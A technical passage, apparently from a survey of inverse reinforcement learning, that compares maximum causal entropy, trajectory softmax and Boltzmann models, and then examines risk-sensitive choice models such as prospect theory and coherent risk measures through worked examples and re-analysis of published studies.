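$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s))}.$$

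The first two lines define the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equation, the standard recursion for planning, sets the value of a state to the value of the best action in it. The soft version replaces this maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With $n$ actions, the result exceeds the maximum by at most $(\log n)/\beta$.

### Deriving causal entropy from feature matching

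Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey started from imitation rather than from a theory of how people choose. Suppose the person's reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$. We don't know $\theta$, but we can measure the person's average feature counts, such as 0.4 steps on the rug and 12 steps in total per walk. A machine that matches these averages earns the same expected reward as the person, whatever $\theta$ is, because the expected reward is a weighted sum of the averages.

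Usually no perfectly optimal policy matches the averages, but many random ones do. To pick one, we take the policy with the highest causal entropy,

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

"Causal" means we measure the randomness of each action given only what the person knew at the time. A commuter choosing a train in the morning doesn't know whether the evening train will be late, so the morning choice cannot depend on it.

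To maximise this entropy subject to the matching condition, attach a multiplier to each feature. If $D$ stands for the demonstrations, the Lagrangian is

$$\Lambda(\pi, \theta) = H(\pi) + \theta^\top\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The demonstration term does not depend on $\pi$. For a fixed $\theta$, the best policy therefore maximises

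$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\theta^\top \phi(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

which is expected reward plus a bonus for randomness at each step. The multipliers have turned into the reward weights. Here $\beta$ is 1, because the scale of $\theta$ absorbs it.

We can solve this backwards from the last step. There, the policy maximises $\sum_a \pi(a)\,(r(a) - \log \pi(a))$ with probabilities that sum to one. As in the entropy argument for a single choice, the solution makes $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{r(a)}$, and substituting this back gives the step a value of $\log \sum_a e^{r(a)}$. One step earlier, each action is worth $Q^{\text{soft}}$, which is its reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the last step, so the same calculation applies with $Q^{\text{soft}}$ in place of $r$. Repeating it back to the first step gives the soft Bellman equations.

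The weights $\theta$ still have to come from the data. Ignoring discounting, the log-probability of each observed action is its reward plus the expected soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the current one. When we add these up along many trajectories and average, the soft values cancel except at the start, and the mean log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - V^{\text{soft}}_\theta(s_0)$$

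plus terms that do not involve $\theta$. Its gradient has the same form as for a single choice:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

the person's feature counts minus the model's. Each update needs a backward pass to compute the soft values and a forward pass to compute the expected feature counts. Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation assumes the observed transitions follow the known probabilities, which is only approximately true in a finite data set. They add that the likelihood version also accepts a non-linear reward, such as a neural network, and seems to work well in practice, although the argument from feature matching no longer supports it.

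Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss when we know only the feature averages and the transition probabilities. The worst case is taken over all behaviour consistent with them. This is a good reason to predict with the model when we know little else, but it doesn't show that $\theta$ is what the person wants.

"Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy" tested the model on a simulated helicopter. The demonstrations were five flawed attempts to hover, each 100 steps long, made by adding noise to an optimal controller. A maximum-margin method did poorly because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the same features as the demonstrations. The controller that was optimal for the maximum causal entropy cost function did better than the demonstrations when scored by the true cost. The test suited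 the model, which assumes random errors, because the errors in the demonstrations came from added noise.

### A gamble

The models differ in how they handle chance. Suppose a person chooses once between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 2 or 0 with equal odds. With $\beta = 1$, trajectory softmax gives:

| Trajectory | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, receives 1 | $e^1 = 2.72$ | 0.393 |
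| Risky, receives 2 | $0.5 \times e^2 = 3.69$ | 0.534 |
| Risky, receives 0 | $0.5 \times e^0 = 0.50$ | 0.072 |

The person takes the risk with probability of about 0.61. Under maximum causal entropy, the risky action is worth its average payoff of 1, the same as the safe action's, so the probability is 0.5. Softmax over $Q^*$ also gives 0.5.

Trajectory softmax goes wrong because it treats good luck as something the person can choose. It gives the winning trajectory a probability of 0.534, but no behavior could produce that probability, since even someone who always gambled would win only half the time. Gleave and Toyer describe the formula as letting the person choose an outcome of probability $p$ in exchange for a deduction of $\log(1/p)$ from the reward. Here the deduction for a win is $\log 2 = 0.69$, which leaves 1.31 of the prize, still more than the safe payment.

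Under trajectory softmax, the size of a possible loss hardly matters. Gleave and Toyer give a version of an example from Ziebart's thesis, in which a shortcut leads half the time to a state worth −100. Changing the losing outcome in our gamble from 0 to −100 lowers the risky action's average reward to −49. Trajectory softmax still gives that action a probability of 0.58, whereas maximum causal entropy gives it about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

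This behaviour is the same as having a particular risk-seeking utility function. To get the probability of an action under trajectory softmax, add the weights of all the trajectories that begin with it. In the gamble, this gives

$$P(a) \propto \sum_o p(o \mid a)\, e^{\beta R(o)} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R} \mid a\big] = e^{\beta C(a)}, \qquad C(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R} \mid a\big],$$

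where $o$ runs over the outcomes of $a$. $C(a)$ is the certainty equivalent of the action for someone with utility $u(x) = e^{\beta x}$, meaning the sure payment they would value as highly as the gamble. Because this utility curves upwards, the certainty equivalent is above the average payoff whenever the outcome is uncertain. For the gamble between 2 and 0 it is 1.43. Over several steps without discounting, trajectory softmax is the soft Bellman recursion with the expected value of the next state, $\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$, replaced by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\beta V(s')}$.

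In trajectory softmax, raising $\beta$ therefore makes choices more consistent and also makes the person more risk-seeking. At $\beta = 3$ the person gambles 91% of the time, and this rises towards 100% as $\beta$ goes to infinity, although a perfect maximiser of expected reward would be indifferent.

The error carries over to the inferred reward. Suppose a person takes the gamble half the time, and we know the gamble's payoffs but have to infer what the safe option is worth to them. Maximum causal entropy gives a value of 1. Trajectory softmax gives 1.43, because under that model the person would gamble more than half the time if the safe option were worth only 1.

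A related mistake is to maximise the entropy of the whole trajectory over the policies a person could follow. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so the modelled person gets a bonus for any randomness in the environment. An action that tosses a coin would earn an extra $\log 2$ even if both sides gave a reward of 1, and the person would choose it over a certain reward of 1 two times in three. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that causal entropy removes this bonus, which would otherwise draw the learned policy to the most random parts of the environment. The formulas are easy to mix up, and *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) corrects a published claim that used the reward instead of the soft Q-value in the causal-entropy solution for stochastic environments.

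### A fork with more paths on one side

The models also differ in how they count later options, even when every action has a certain outcome. Suppose a person first turns left or right. Left leads to one path, and right leads to a second junction with three paths. All four paths are equally good.

Under softmax over $Q^*$, the person goes left with probability 0.5 because the best path after a left turn is as good as the best path after a right turn. Each of the three right-hand paths then has probability 1/6. Trajectory softmax gives each of the four equally good paths a probability of 0.25. Maximum causal entropy also gives 0.25 for going left, because the soft value of the second junction includes an extra $(\log 3)/\beta$ for its three options, which makes the odds of turning right 3 to 1.

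Rawat and Rust call the first result label bias, since a path with fewer branches gets a higher probability even if its total reward is the same. Whether this is a bias depends on how different the paths are. If they are four quite different walks, there seems to be little reason for one to be three times as popular as each of the others. But if the three on the right differ only by a few centimetres, the person is choosing between left and right, and 0.5 is the more sensible probability for the left path.

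This difference between the models can reverse an inferred preference. Suppose 40 out of 100 people go left and the rest divide evenly among the other paths. Let $\theta$ be the extra reward for the left path, with $\beta = 1$. Under maximum causal entropy, the probability of going left is $e^\theta/(e^\theta + 3)$, which equals 0.4 when $\theta = \log 2 = 0.69$. Under softmax over $Q^*$, it is $e^\theta/(e^\theta + 1)$, which equals 0.4 when $\theta = -0.41$. Both models fit the data exactly, but the first estimate implies that people like the left path and the second that they dislike it.

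The models differ because they make different assumptions about foresight. Softmax over $Q^*$ assumes that people plan as if they will never make a mistake later, and then make mistakes. In the soft version, maximum causal entropy, planning takes the later randomness into account, which is why Rawat and Rust call it internally consistent. But it counts this randomness as a benefit. Suppose a later state offers one option worth 1 and another worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, a person picks the better option only 73% of the time and so collects 0.73 on average, but softmax over $Q^*$ values reaching that state at 1, and maximum causal entropy values it at 1.31. A person who knows they tend to miss a certain turning might take a longer road to avoid it, but neither model predicts this.

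### When the models agree

The three models are the same for a single choice whose outcome doesn't depend on chance. If the outcome does depend on chance, the two action-by-action models are still the same, but trajectory softmax can differ from them, as in the gamble.

Over several steps, trajectory softmax and maximum causal entropy coincide if the environment is deterministic, the starting state is fixed and there is no discounting. The probability of a trajectory under maximum causal entropy is then the product of its action probabilities, so

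$$\log P(\xi) = \beta \sum_t \big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\text{soft}}(s_t)\big) = \beta\big(R(\xi) - V^{\text{soft}}(s_0)\big).$$

The second step works because, when transitions are deterministic, each soft Q-value is the reward plus the soft value of the next state, so the intermediate soft values cancel. The result is trajectory softmax with $Z = e^{\beta V^{\text{soft}}(s_0)}$. With discounting, Gleave and Toyer recover the same form only by raising the probability of the action at each time $t$ to the power $\gamma^t$, which no longer gives ordinary probabilities.

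Softmax over $Q^*$ agrees with maximum causal entropy when every action available in a state leads to the same expected bonus for later options. This is true at the last step, and when a person repeatedly faces the same menu regardless of what they choose. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the bonus disappears and both models approach hard optimality.

Assuming a deterministic environment makes large problems easier to handle. Exact maximum causal entropy needs a table of states and their transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer describe two methods that avoid the table and have scaled to simulated robots. Guided cost learning, which is based on trajectory softmax, estimates the gradient from sampled trajectories. Adversarial IRL trains a network to distinguish the person's actions from those of a learned policy. It can be derived from maximum causal entropy, but many of its main results hold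 only in deterministic environments. A system that uses such methods when outcomes depend on chance may therefore misjudge people's attitude to risk.

### Letting the noise vary from place to place

In all three models, one $\beta$ covers every situation. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is unrealistic. A taxi driver looking for customers may choose more carefully in some areas than in others, depending on the likely profit or how dense the streets are. Bui and colleagues give each state its own weight $w(s)$ on the entropy bonus, so that

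$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/w(s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/w(s)}}, \qquad V(s) = w(s) \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/w(s)}.$$

This amounts to a separate $\beta = 1/w(s)$ in each state. If one turn is better than another by 1, a driver takes it 88% of the time where the weight is 0.5 and 62% of the time where it is 2. The method models $w$ as a function of state features and learns it along with the reward. Bui and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier algorithms on both human and simulated demonstrations.

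The extra freedom makes the reward harder to identify. Choices within a single state cannot separate the weight from the scale of the reward, so the method must rely on features that states share. Under the formula for $V(s)$, a junction with three equally good exits also gains $w(s)\log 3$ in value, which is 2.2 if the weight is 2 and 0.55 if it is 0.5. If the weight measures carelessness, the model makes the odd prediction that drivers will take detours to reach places where they choose carelessly.

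### The same model in economics

In 1987 the economist John Rust derived the same equations from different assumptions. He extended McFadden's model of hidden tastes from single choices to sequences. At each step, the person takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \eta(a)$, where the hidden parts $\eta(a)$ are new Gumbel draws with scale $\sigma$, shifted to have mean zero.

Before the person sees the draws, the expected value of being in state $s$ is $\sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$. This is the soft value with $\beta = 1/\sigma$, so the person plans with the soft Bellman equations and appears to the observer to choose by softmax over soft Q-values. Economists call this model dynamic discrete choice, and route choice researchers use a version called recursive logit.

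The entropy bonus here is the average hidden reward of the actions a person takes. When the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, the hidden part of its reward is $-\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$ on average. An action that people take only 10% of the time must have had something unusual in its favour when they took it, worth $2.3\sigma$ on average. For an action they take 90% of the time, the figure is only $0.11\sigma$. Averaging over actions gives exactly $\sigma$ times the entropy of the policy. Rawat and Rust prefer this interpretation because they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

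As with the tea and coffee orders, how to help a person depends on which reading is right. Suppose someone closes one of the four equally good paths at the fork. People lose $\sigma(\log 4 - \log 3)$ on average, or 0.29 when $\sigma = 1$, if the variation in their routes reflects real tastes, but nothing if it reflects carelessness.

The hidden-taste reading requires tastes to be drawn independently at every step. A person who is tired in the morning is probably still tired in the afternoon, but the model doesn't allow for that. Rawat and Rust say that researchers assume both this independence and the Gumbel distribution to save computation. Methods that drop the independence assumption exist but are slow.

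### Fitting the model without repeated planning

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm and the gradient method for maximum causal entropy both solve the soft Bellman equations again for every candidate $\theta$, which takes a lot of computation. In 1993, V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a method that avoids this when rewards are linear in known features. It first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data, then computes everything that depends on future behaviour once, before searching for $\theta$. However, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over to the estimate of $\theta$.

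*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes this idea further. In the simplest case, the analyst names a reference action $a^\dagger$ in each state and sets its reward to zero. A standard classifier estimates $\pi(a \mid s)$, and a standard regression method solves

$$W(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s', a^\dagger).$$

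The reward is then $r(s,a) = W(s,a) - W(s,a^\dagger)$.

We can check this on the fork where 40% of people go left. We use turning right as the reference action at the first junction and any of the three paths at the second. At the second junction, $W$ is $\log \frac{1}{3} = -1.10$ for every path. At the first, it is $\log 0.4 = -0.92$ for turning left and $\log 0.6 - 1.10 = -1.61$ for turning right. The difference, 0.69, is the left path's extra reward. This is the same answer as before, found without a search over $\theta$.

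An earlier method, DeepPQR, also relies on a reference action, but its estimates get worse when people rarely take it. The 2025 method can instead fix the average reward over several actions. In the paper's experiments, it recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey covers other recent ways to save computation or avoid assumptions. Oğuz and Bray (2026) remove the inner planning loop and report speed-ups of up to a thousand times. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) work from observed transitions, so the analyst doesn't have to specify the transition probabilities. This helps when those probabilities are hard to describe, as in Lee and colleagues' (2026) study of serialised fiction readers, where the next state depends on the content of the next episode. Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting the series to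 zero, which let them separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to the next one.

If the analyst can choose the environment, better data can replace some of these assumptions. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first observes an expert in each available environment in turn. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments.

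### What the reward means if people choose differently

All these methods return a reward even if people do not choose by maximum causal entropy, because almost any behaviour is consistent with some reward. A normalisation, such as setting one action's reward to zero, makes that reward unique. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that this reward is still well defined when the model is wrong, but may not be the one the person is pursuing.

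Comparing policies in a fixed environment doesn't require the normalisation, so the analyst doesn't need to know the reward of any reference action. The paper proves that, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount rate stay the same, every reward that fits the behaviour under the model gives the same difference in value between any two policies. The logarithm of the choice probabilities is one such reward. In the fork, these logarithms add up to −0.92 along the left path and −1.61 along each right-hand path, which again differ by 0.69. The result still assumes that people choose by maximum causal entropy.

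If the people at the fork really choose by softmax over $Q^*$, their true extra reward for the left path is −0.41, but every method in this family will estimate it as 0.69. More observations of the same fork will make this estimate more precise but no more accurate. Changing the fork would expose the error. If someone closes two of the three right-hand paths, maximum causal entropy with a reward of 0.69 predicts that 67% of people will go left, whereas softmax over $Q^*$ with a reward of −0.41 predicts that 40% will, as before.

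## Risk-sensitive choice and prospect theory

Maximum causal entropy and softmax over $Q^*$ both score a gamble by its average payoff. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between 100 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 130 dollars. The gamble is worth 104 dollars on average, yet people tend to take the 100. Boltzmann rationality predicts that some people will take the 100 dollars by mistake, but never that most will. To predict that, a choice model also has to describe how people respond to risk.

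### Cumulative prospect theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory (CPT) in 1992 to describe how people choose between gambles. In CPT, people distort the size of each outcome and its probability.

An outcome counts as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, which Kwon and colleagues set at zero. Its value is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^a & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^b & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

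The exponents $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1. An exponent below 1 makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before. With $a = 0.88$, the median that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, 100 dollars have a value of 57.5 and 200 dollars a value of 105.9, which is less than double. This makes people cautious about gains. But losing a second hundred dollars hurts less than losing the first, so people may gamble to escape a sure loss.

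The factor $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. If it is above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. With $\lambda = 2$ and no curvature, a coin toss that wins 150 or loses 100 has a value of 75 − 100 = −25, so the person refuses it even though it pays 25 on average.

Probabilities pass through a weighting function,

$$w(p) = \frac{p^g}{\big(p^g + (1-p)^g\big)^{1/g}}.$$

Losses use the same formula with an exponent of their own. If $g = 1$, there is no distortion. Tversky and Kahneman's median for gains was $g = 0.61$, which gives:

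| True probability | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

In CPT, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. In the choice between a sure 100 dollars and an 80% chance of 130, the 80% chance gets a weight of 0.61 and the 130 dollars a subjective value of 72.5, so the gamble is worth about 44. The sure payment is worth 57.5, so CPT predicts the cautious choice that Kwon and colleagues describe.

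The word "cumulative" refers to gambles with several prizes. If people distorted each probability separately, four prizes of about 100 dollars with a 5% chance each would have a total weight of 0.53, twice the weight of a single 20% chance of 100 dollars. CPT avoids this by ordering the gains from best to worst and giving the $k$-th one the weight

$$\omega_k = w(p_1 + \dots + p_k) - w(p_1 + \dots + p_{k-1}).$$

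For losses, the sum starts from the worst outcome. If a lottery pays 100 with probability 0.05, 50 with probability 0.15 and nothing otherwise, the weights are 0.13, 0.13 and 0.74. The top prize therefore gets more weight than its probability, and the middle prize gets slightly less. When a gamble mixes gains and losses, the weights may not sum to one. Kwon and colleagues rescale them so that they do, but Tversky and Kahneman did not.

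CPT by itself says which gamble a person values most. To get choice probabilities, Kwon and colleagues put a softmax on top:

$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_k \omega_k\, v(x_k)\Big).$$

If all the exponents and $\lambda$ equal 1, the CPT model is the same as Boltzmann rationality applied to the average reward, so it can always fit a set of choices at least as well as the Boltzmann model. It has up to six adjustable parameters, compared with one for the Boltzmann model.

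### A yellow light

Kwon and colleagues first compared the two models in a survey of 30 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine.

The chance of a red light was 95% in the high-risk version and 5% in the low-risk version. Some questions gave the chance, some gave a frequency (the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars), and some gave no figure. People answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

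Most people stopped in every version. Under the survey's payoffs, stopping was the better choice at high risk and the worse one at low risk. Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the KL divergence between its predictions and the shares of people who stopped and accelerated, so lower is better. CPT averaged −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3. The difference came from the low-risk version, and at high risk the two models were about equally accurate. On control questions where one option was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time, so they presumably understood the task.

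In the fitted CPT model, people stop because they exaggerate both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it, which agrees with the theory. A 5% chance of a 500-dollar ticket costs 25 dollars on average, but with a weight of 0.13 it counts as about 66 dollars.

The scores are weaker evidence for CPT than they seem, because Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the same shares they used to score them. Each version offers two options, so it yields only one number, the share of drivers who stopped. CPT has enough parameters to match any share. The Boltzmann model can match that share only when the majority chooses the option with the higher average reward, so CPT was certain to score better when the majority chose the other option. In a follow-up simulation, Kwon and colleagues kept the high-risk version and varied the share of drivers who accelerated. CPT again did better only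 when many drivers made the worse choice.

### Stacking cups with a robot

The other studies used a robot arm that helped people stack five cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell, while an unstable tower earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time.

In an online survey, 50 people watched five videos of each tower and then chose one to build. The unstable tower stayed up in only one of its videos, and people "overwhelmingly preferred" the stable one. CPT scored −8.7 and the Boltzmann model −1.3, again on the shares used for fitting. Kwon and colleagues report very small p-values, but their test for this study has 29 degrees of freedom, which is consistent with the 30 sets of parameters their fitting algorithm drew, not with the 50 participants. The p-values therefore seem to reflect variation among the fitted parameters rather than among people.

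After ten practice rounds, ten people then built towers with the real robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the Boltzmann model, it predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup its partner wanted. When it used the CPT model instead, people finished sooner and the arm travelled less far. Participants also rated the work as more efficient and slightly preferred the CPT robot, though this preference fell just short of statistical significance. This is good evidence that predicting the right tower helps. However, the study does not test the details of CPT, because a robot programmed to predict that people always build stable towers would have helped just as much.

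In a stricter test, reported in an appendix, 17 people played two maze games without knowing which of two sets of rewards applied, one with a probability of 95% and the other 5%. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's moves in one maze and scored them on the other. CPT predicted the new moves better on average. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 players passed up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, and 15 avoided a route with a 5% chance of losing 10, although it was better on average. Someone who overweights small chances would do both. This result is stronger evidence than the survey scores because the extra parameters were tested on choices they had not been fitted to.

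### Twenty points for sure

The tower choice is simple enough to check by hand. The unstable tower is worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, against 20 for the stable one. Under the Boltzmann model, a person builds the stable tower with probability

$$P(\text{stable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(21 - 20)}},$$

which is at most one half for any $\beta$ of zero or more. The best the model can do with a majority for the stable tower is to set $\beta = 0$ and predict a coin toss. If the reported scores use natural logarithms, −1.3 is about what a coin toss scores when 85% of people choose the stable tower.

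CPT with Tversky and Kahneman's medians also gets the majority wrong. The values are

$$\text{stable: } 20^{0.88} = 13.96, \qquad \text{unstable: } w(0.2) \times 105^{0.88} = 0.261 \times 60.07 = 15.66.$$

The curvature of the value function favours the stable tower, but the overweighting of the 20% chance has a larger effect in the opposite direction. The model that Kwon and colleagues fitted must therefore have had parameters other than $a = 0.88$ and $g = 0.61$. With $g$ at 0.61, $a$ would have to be below about 0.81, and with $a$ at 0.88, $g$ would have to be above about 0.85 or below about 0.45.

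So the tower result supports a flexible model of risk, but not the pattern prospect theory is known for. The maze result does fit that pattern. With the same median parameters, a 5% chance of 25 points has a value of 2.24 and a sure 2 points has a value of 1.84, so the model predicts that players will take the gamble, as most did.

With a different reference point, the medians would predict the stable tower. If people regard the 20 points as already theirs, the unstable tower is a 20% chance of gaining 85 and an 80% chance of losing 20. With exponents of 0.88 and 0.61 for both gains and losses, the gain contributes 13.0 and the loss $-8.5\lambda$. CPT then predicts the stable tower for any $\lambda$ above about 1.5, and Tversky and Kahneman's median was 2.25. CPT has no rule for where the reference point lies, so the analyst has to choose it, and here that choice reverses the prediction.

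### Risk attitude or reward?

In all these studies, the experimenters told people the payoffs, and the models treated those payoffs as the reward. When the reward is unknown and has to be inferred, the preference for the stable tower no longer counts against Boltzmann rationality, because a different reward function can explain it.

For example, the reward might grow with the square root of the points. The stable tower is then worth 4.47 and the unstable one 0.2 × 10.25 = 2.05, and the Boltzmann model predicts a clear majority for the stable tower. Much less curvature is enough: if the reward is the points raised to some power, any power below 0.97 makes the stable tower the better choice. Here are three explanations that each predict exactly the 75% seen in the laboratory:

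| Explanation | Stable | Unstable | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is the square root of the points | 4.47 | 2.05 | 0.45 |
| Person treats the 20% chance as 14% | 20 | 14.7 | 0.21 |
| Person dislikes a collapse as much as losing 5 points | 20 | 17 | 0.37 |

The square-root explanation is also a special case of CPT, with $a = 0.5$ and no distortion of probabilities. The formula is the same whether an analyst treats the curvature as part of the reward or as a risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that most IRL models assume people are risk-neutral, so any attitude to risk ends up in the inferred reward.

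A machine that helps people needs to know which explanation is right. If 105 points matter only a little more to the person than 20, the machine should build the stable tower. If the person wants as many points as possible but misjudges the odds, it should build the unstable tower, which earns an average of 2,100 points over 100 rounds, compared with 2,000 for the stable one. If the person hates a mess, the machine might look for a way to catch the falling cups.

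Repeating the choice with all the points multiplied by ten can separate the explanations. Under the first two, the majority for the stable tower grows because the gap between the towers grows. Under the third, a collapse still subtracts a fixed 5 points, so the unstable tower is worth 206 and the stable one 200. If the majority switches to the unstable tower, they disliked the collapse.

An experimenter can detect distorted probabilities by halving both chances, so that the person chooses between a 50% chance of 20 points and a 10% chance of 105. Without distortion, this halves the value of both options, so the better one stays better whatever the reward function. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the large prize's weight rises from 26% to 44% of the small prize's weight. If most people now chose the large prize, that would therefore point to distortion.

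An experimenter can measure curvature using only coin tosses, and the measurement does not depend on how people treat probabilities. The person chooses between a toss that pays 100 on heads and 20 on tails and one that pays $y$ on heads and 10 on tails. The experimenter raises $y$ until the person doesn't mind which they get, then repeats the procedure with this amount in place of the 100. Each increase in the heads prize makes up for the same drop in the tails prize, from 20 to 10, so the two increases are worth the same to the person. If they value points linearly, the increases are equal. With a square-root reward and undistorted probabilities, the heads prize goes from 100 to 128 and then to 159, so the second increase is larger.

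These tests are possible because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In ordinary driving, the reward includes time, comfort and the fear of a crash, which an experimenter cannot multiply by ten.

### Coherent risk measures

Researchers in finance often describe attitudes to risk with a risk measure, a rule $\rho$ that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. In the definition given by Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, a coherent risk measure satisfies four conditions:

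- If cost $X$ never exceeds cost $X'$, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(X')$.
- Adding a sure cost $m$ raises the risk by exactly $m$.
- Mixing costs does not add risk: $\rho(cX + (1-c)X') \le c\,\rho(X) + (1-c)\,\rho(X')$ for $c$ between 0 and 1.
- Multiplying a cost by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.

Every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. People whose risk attitude matches such a measure choose as if the worst distribution in the set were the true one.

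A common example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of cases. Someone who considers the worst 98% of cases ignores the luckiest 2%. They value the unstable tower at 19.3 points instead of 21, as if it collapsed 81.6% of the time, so they prefer the stable one. Because the towers' averages are so close, even slight caution can decide the choice, and the 75% majority is therefore very little evidence of how cautious people are.

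Unlike CPT, a coherent measure cannot assign a gamble a value above its average if the set contains the true probabilities. In that case, it cannot account for the 12 maze players who preferred a 5% chance of 25 points, worth 1.25 on average, to a sure 2.

Majumdar and colleagues introduced risk-sensitive IRL in 2017, using coherent risk measures. According to Lazzati and Metelli, the work covered both single decisions and sequences. One version infers only the risk measure from a known reward, and the other estimates both. The setting is narrower than an MDP because the person's actions can't change the probabilities of the random events at each stage. For instance, the probability that a car ahead brakes can't depend on how closely the driver behind is following. Singh and colleagues extended the method in 2018 to decisions with several nested stages, though the environment was still more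 restricted than an MDP. A 2023 method by Cheng and colleagues uses CVaR in ordinary MDPs. It also designs further environments in which to observe the person, because several risk attitudes may fit the behavior seen in one environment.

### Measuring gains and losses from expectations

Ratliff and Mazumdar bring the value function of prospect theory into sequential problems. In their model, the reference point moves with the person's expectations. At each step, the person compares what they get, including the prospects of the next state, with what they expected from the action. Better than expected counts as a gain and worse as a loss. With the reference point at zero surprise, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the number $Q(s,a)$ for which these gains and losses balance:

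$$\mathbb{E}\Big[v\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)\Big] = 0.$$

For the unstable tower, take $\lambda = 2$ and no curvature. Its value $z$ satisfies $0.2(105 - z) = 2 \times 0.8\,z$, which gives $z = 11.7$. The stable tower is still worth 20. Any $\lambda$ above 1.07 gives the stable tower the higher value. The person then chooses by softmax over these values with parameter $\beta$. The model leaves out probability weighting, so it covers only half of CPT.

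The method fits the parameters by following the gradient of the likelihood. The usual prospect value function is hard to fit this way because its slope is infinite at the reference point. Ratliff and Mazumdar added a small constant to keep the slope finite, which made learning faster and more reliable.

In their most useful experiment, they deliberately fitted a wrong model as well as the right one. A simulated agent with a prospect value function moved around a grid in which each move went astray 7% of the time. They fitted a prospect function and an exponential function to 10,000 trajectories. The exponential function has a single parameter and curves the same way for gains and losses. They measured error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The average error was 0.015 for the prospect function and 0.054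 for the exponential one, but both reproduced the agent's most likely path.

A wrong model of risk can thus predict behaviour quite well, at least in this grid. But the agent's reward was known, so the experiment didn't measure how much the wrong model would distort an inferred reward. A second experiment also used simulated agents, this time passengers deciding whether to wait for a lower fare, with real prices and travel times from Uber in Washington, D.C.

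### Utility of the total

Lazzati and Metelli separate the task from the risk attitude. The reward function $r$ describes the task, and an increasing function $U$ describes how much the person values each possible total. The person chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

If $U$ is a straight line, this is ordinary hard optimality. The person avoids risk if $U$ flattens out and seeks risk if it steepens. When the environment is deterministic, $U$ doesn't change the best policy.

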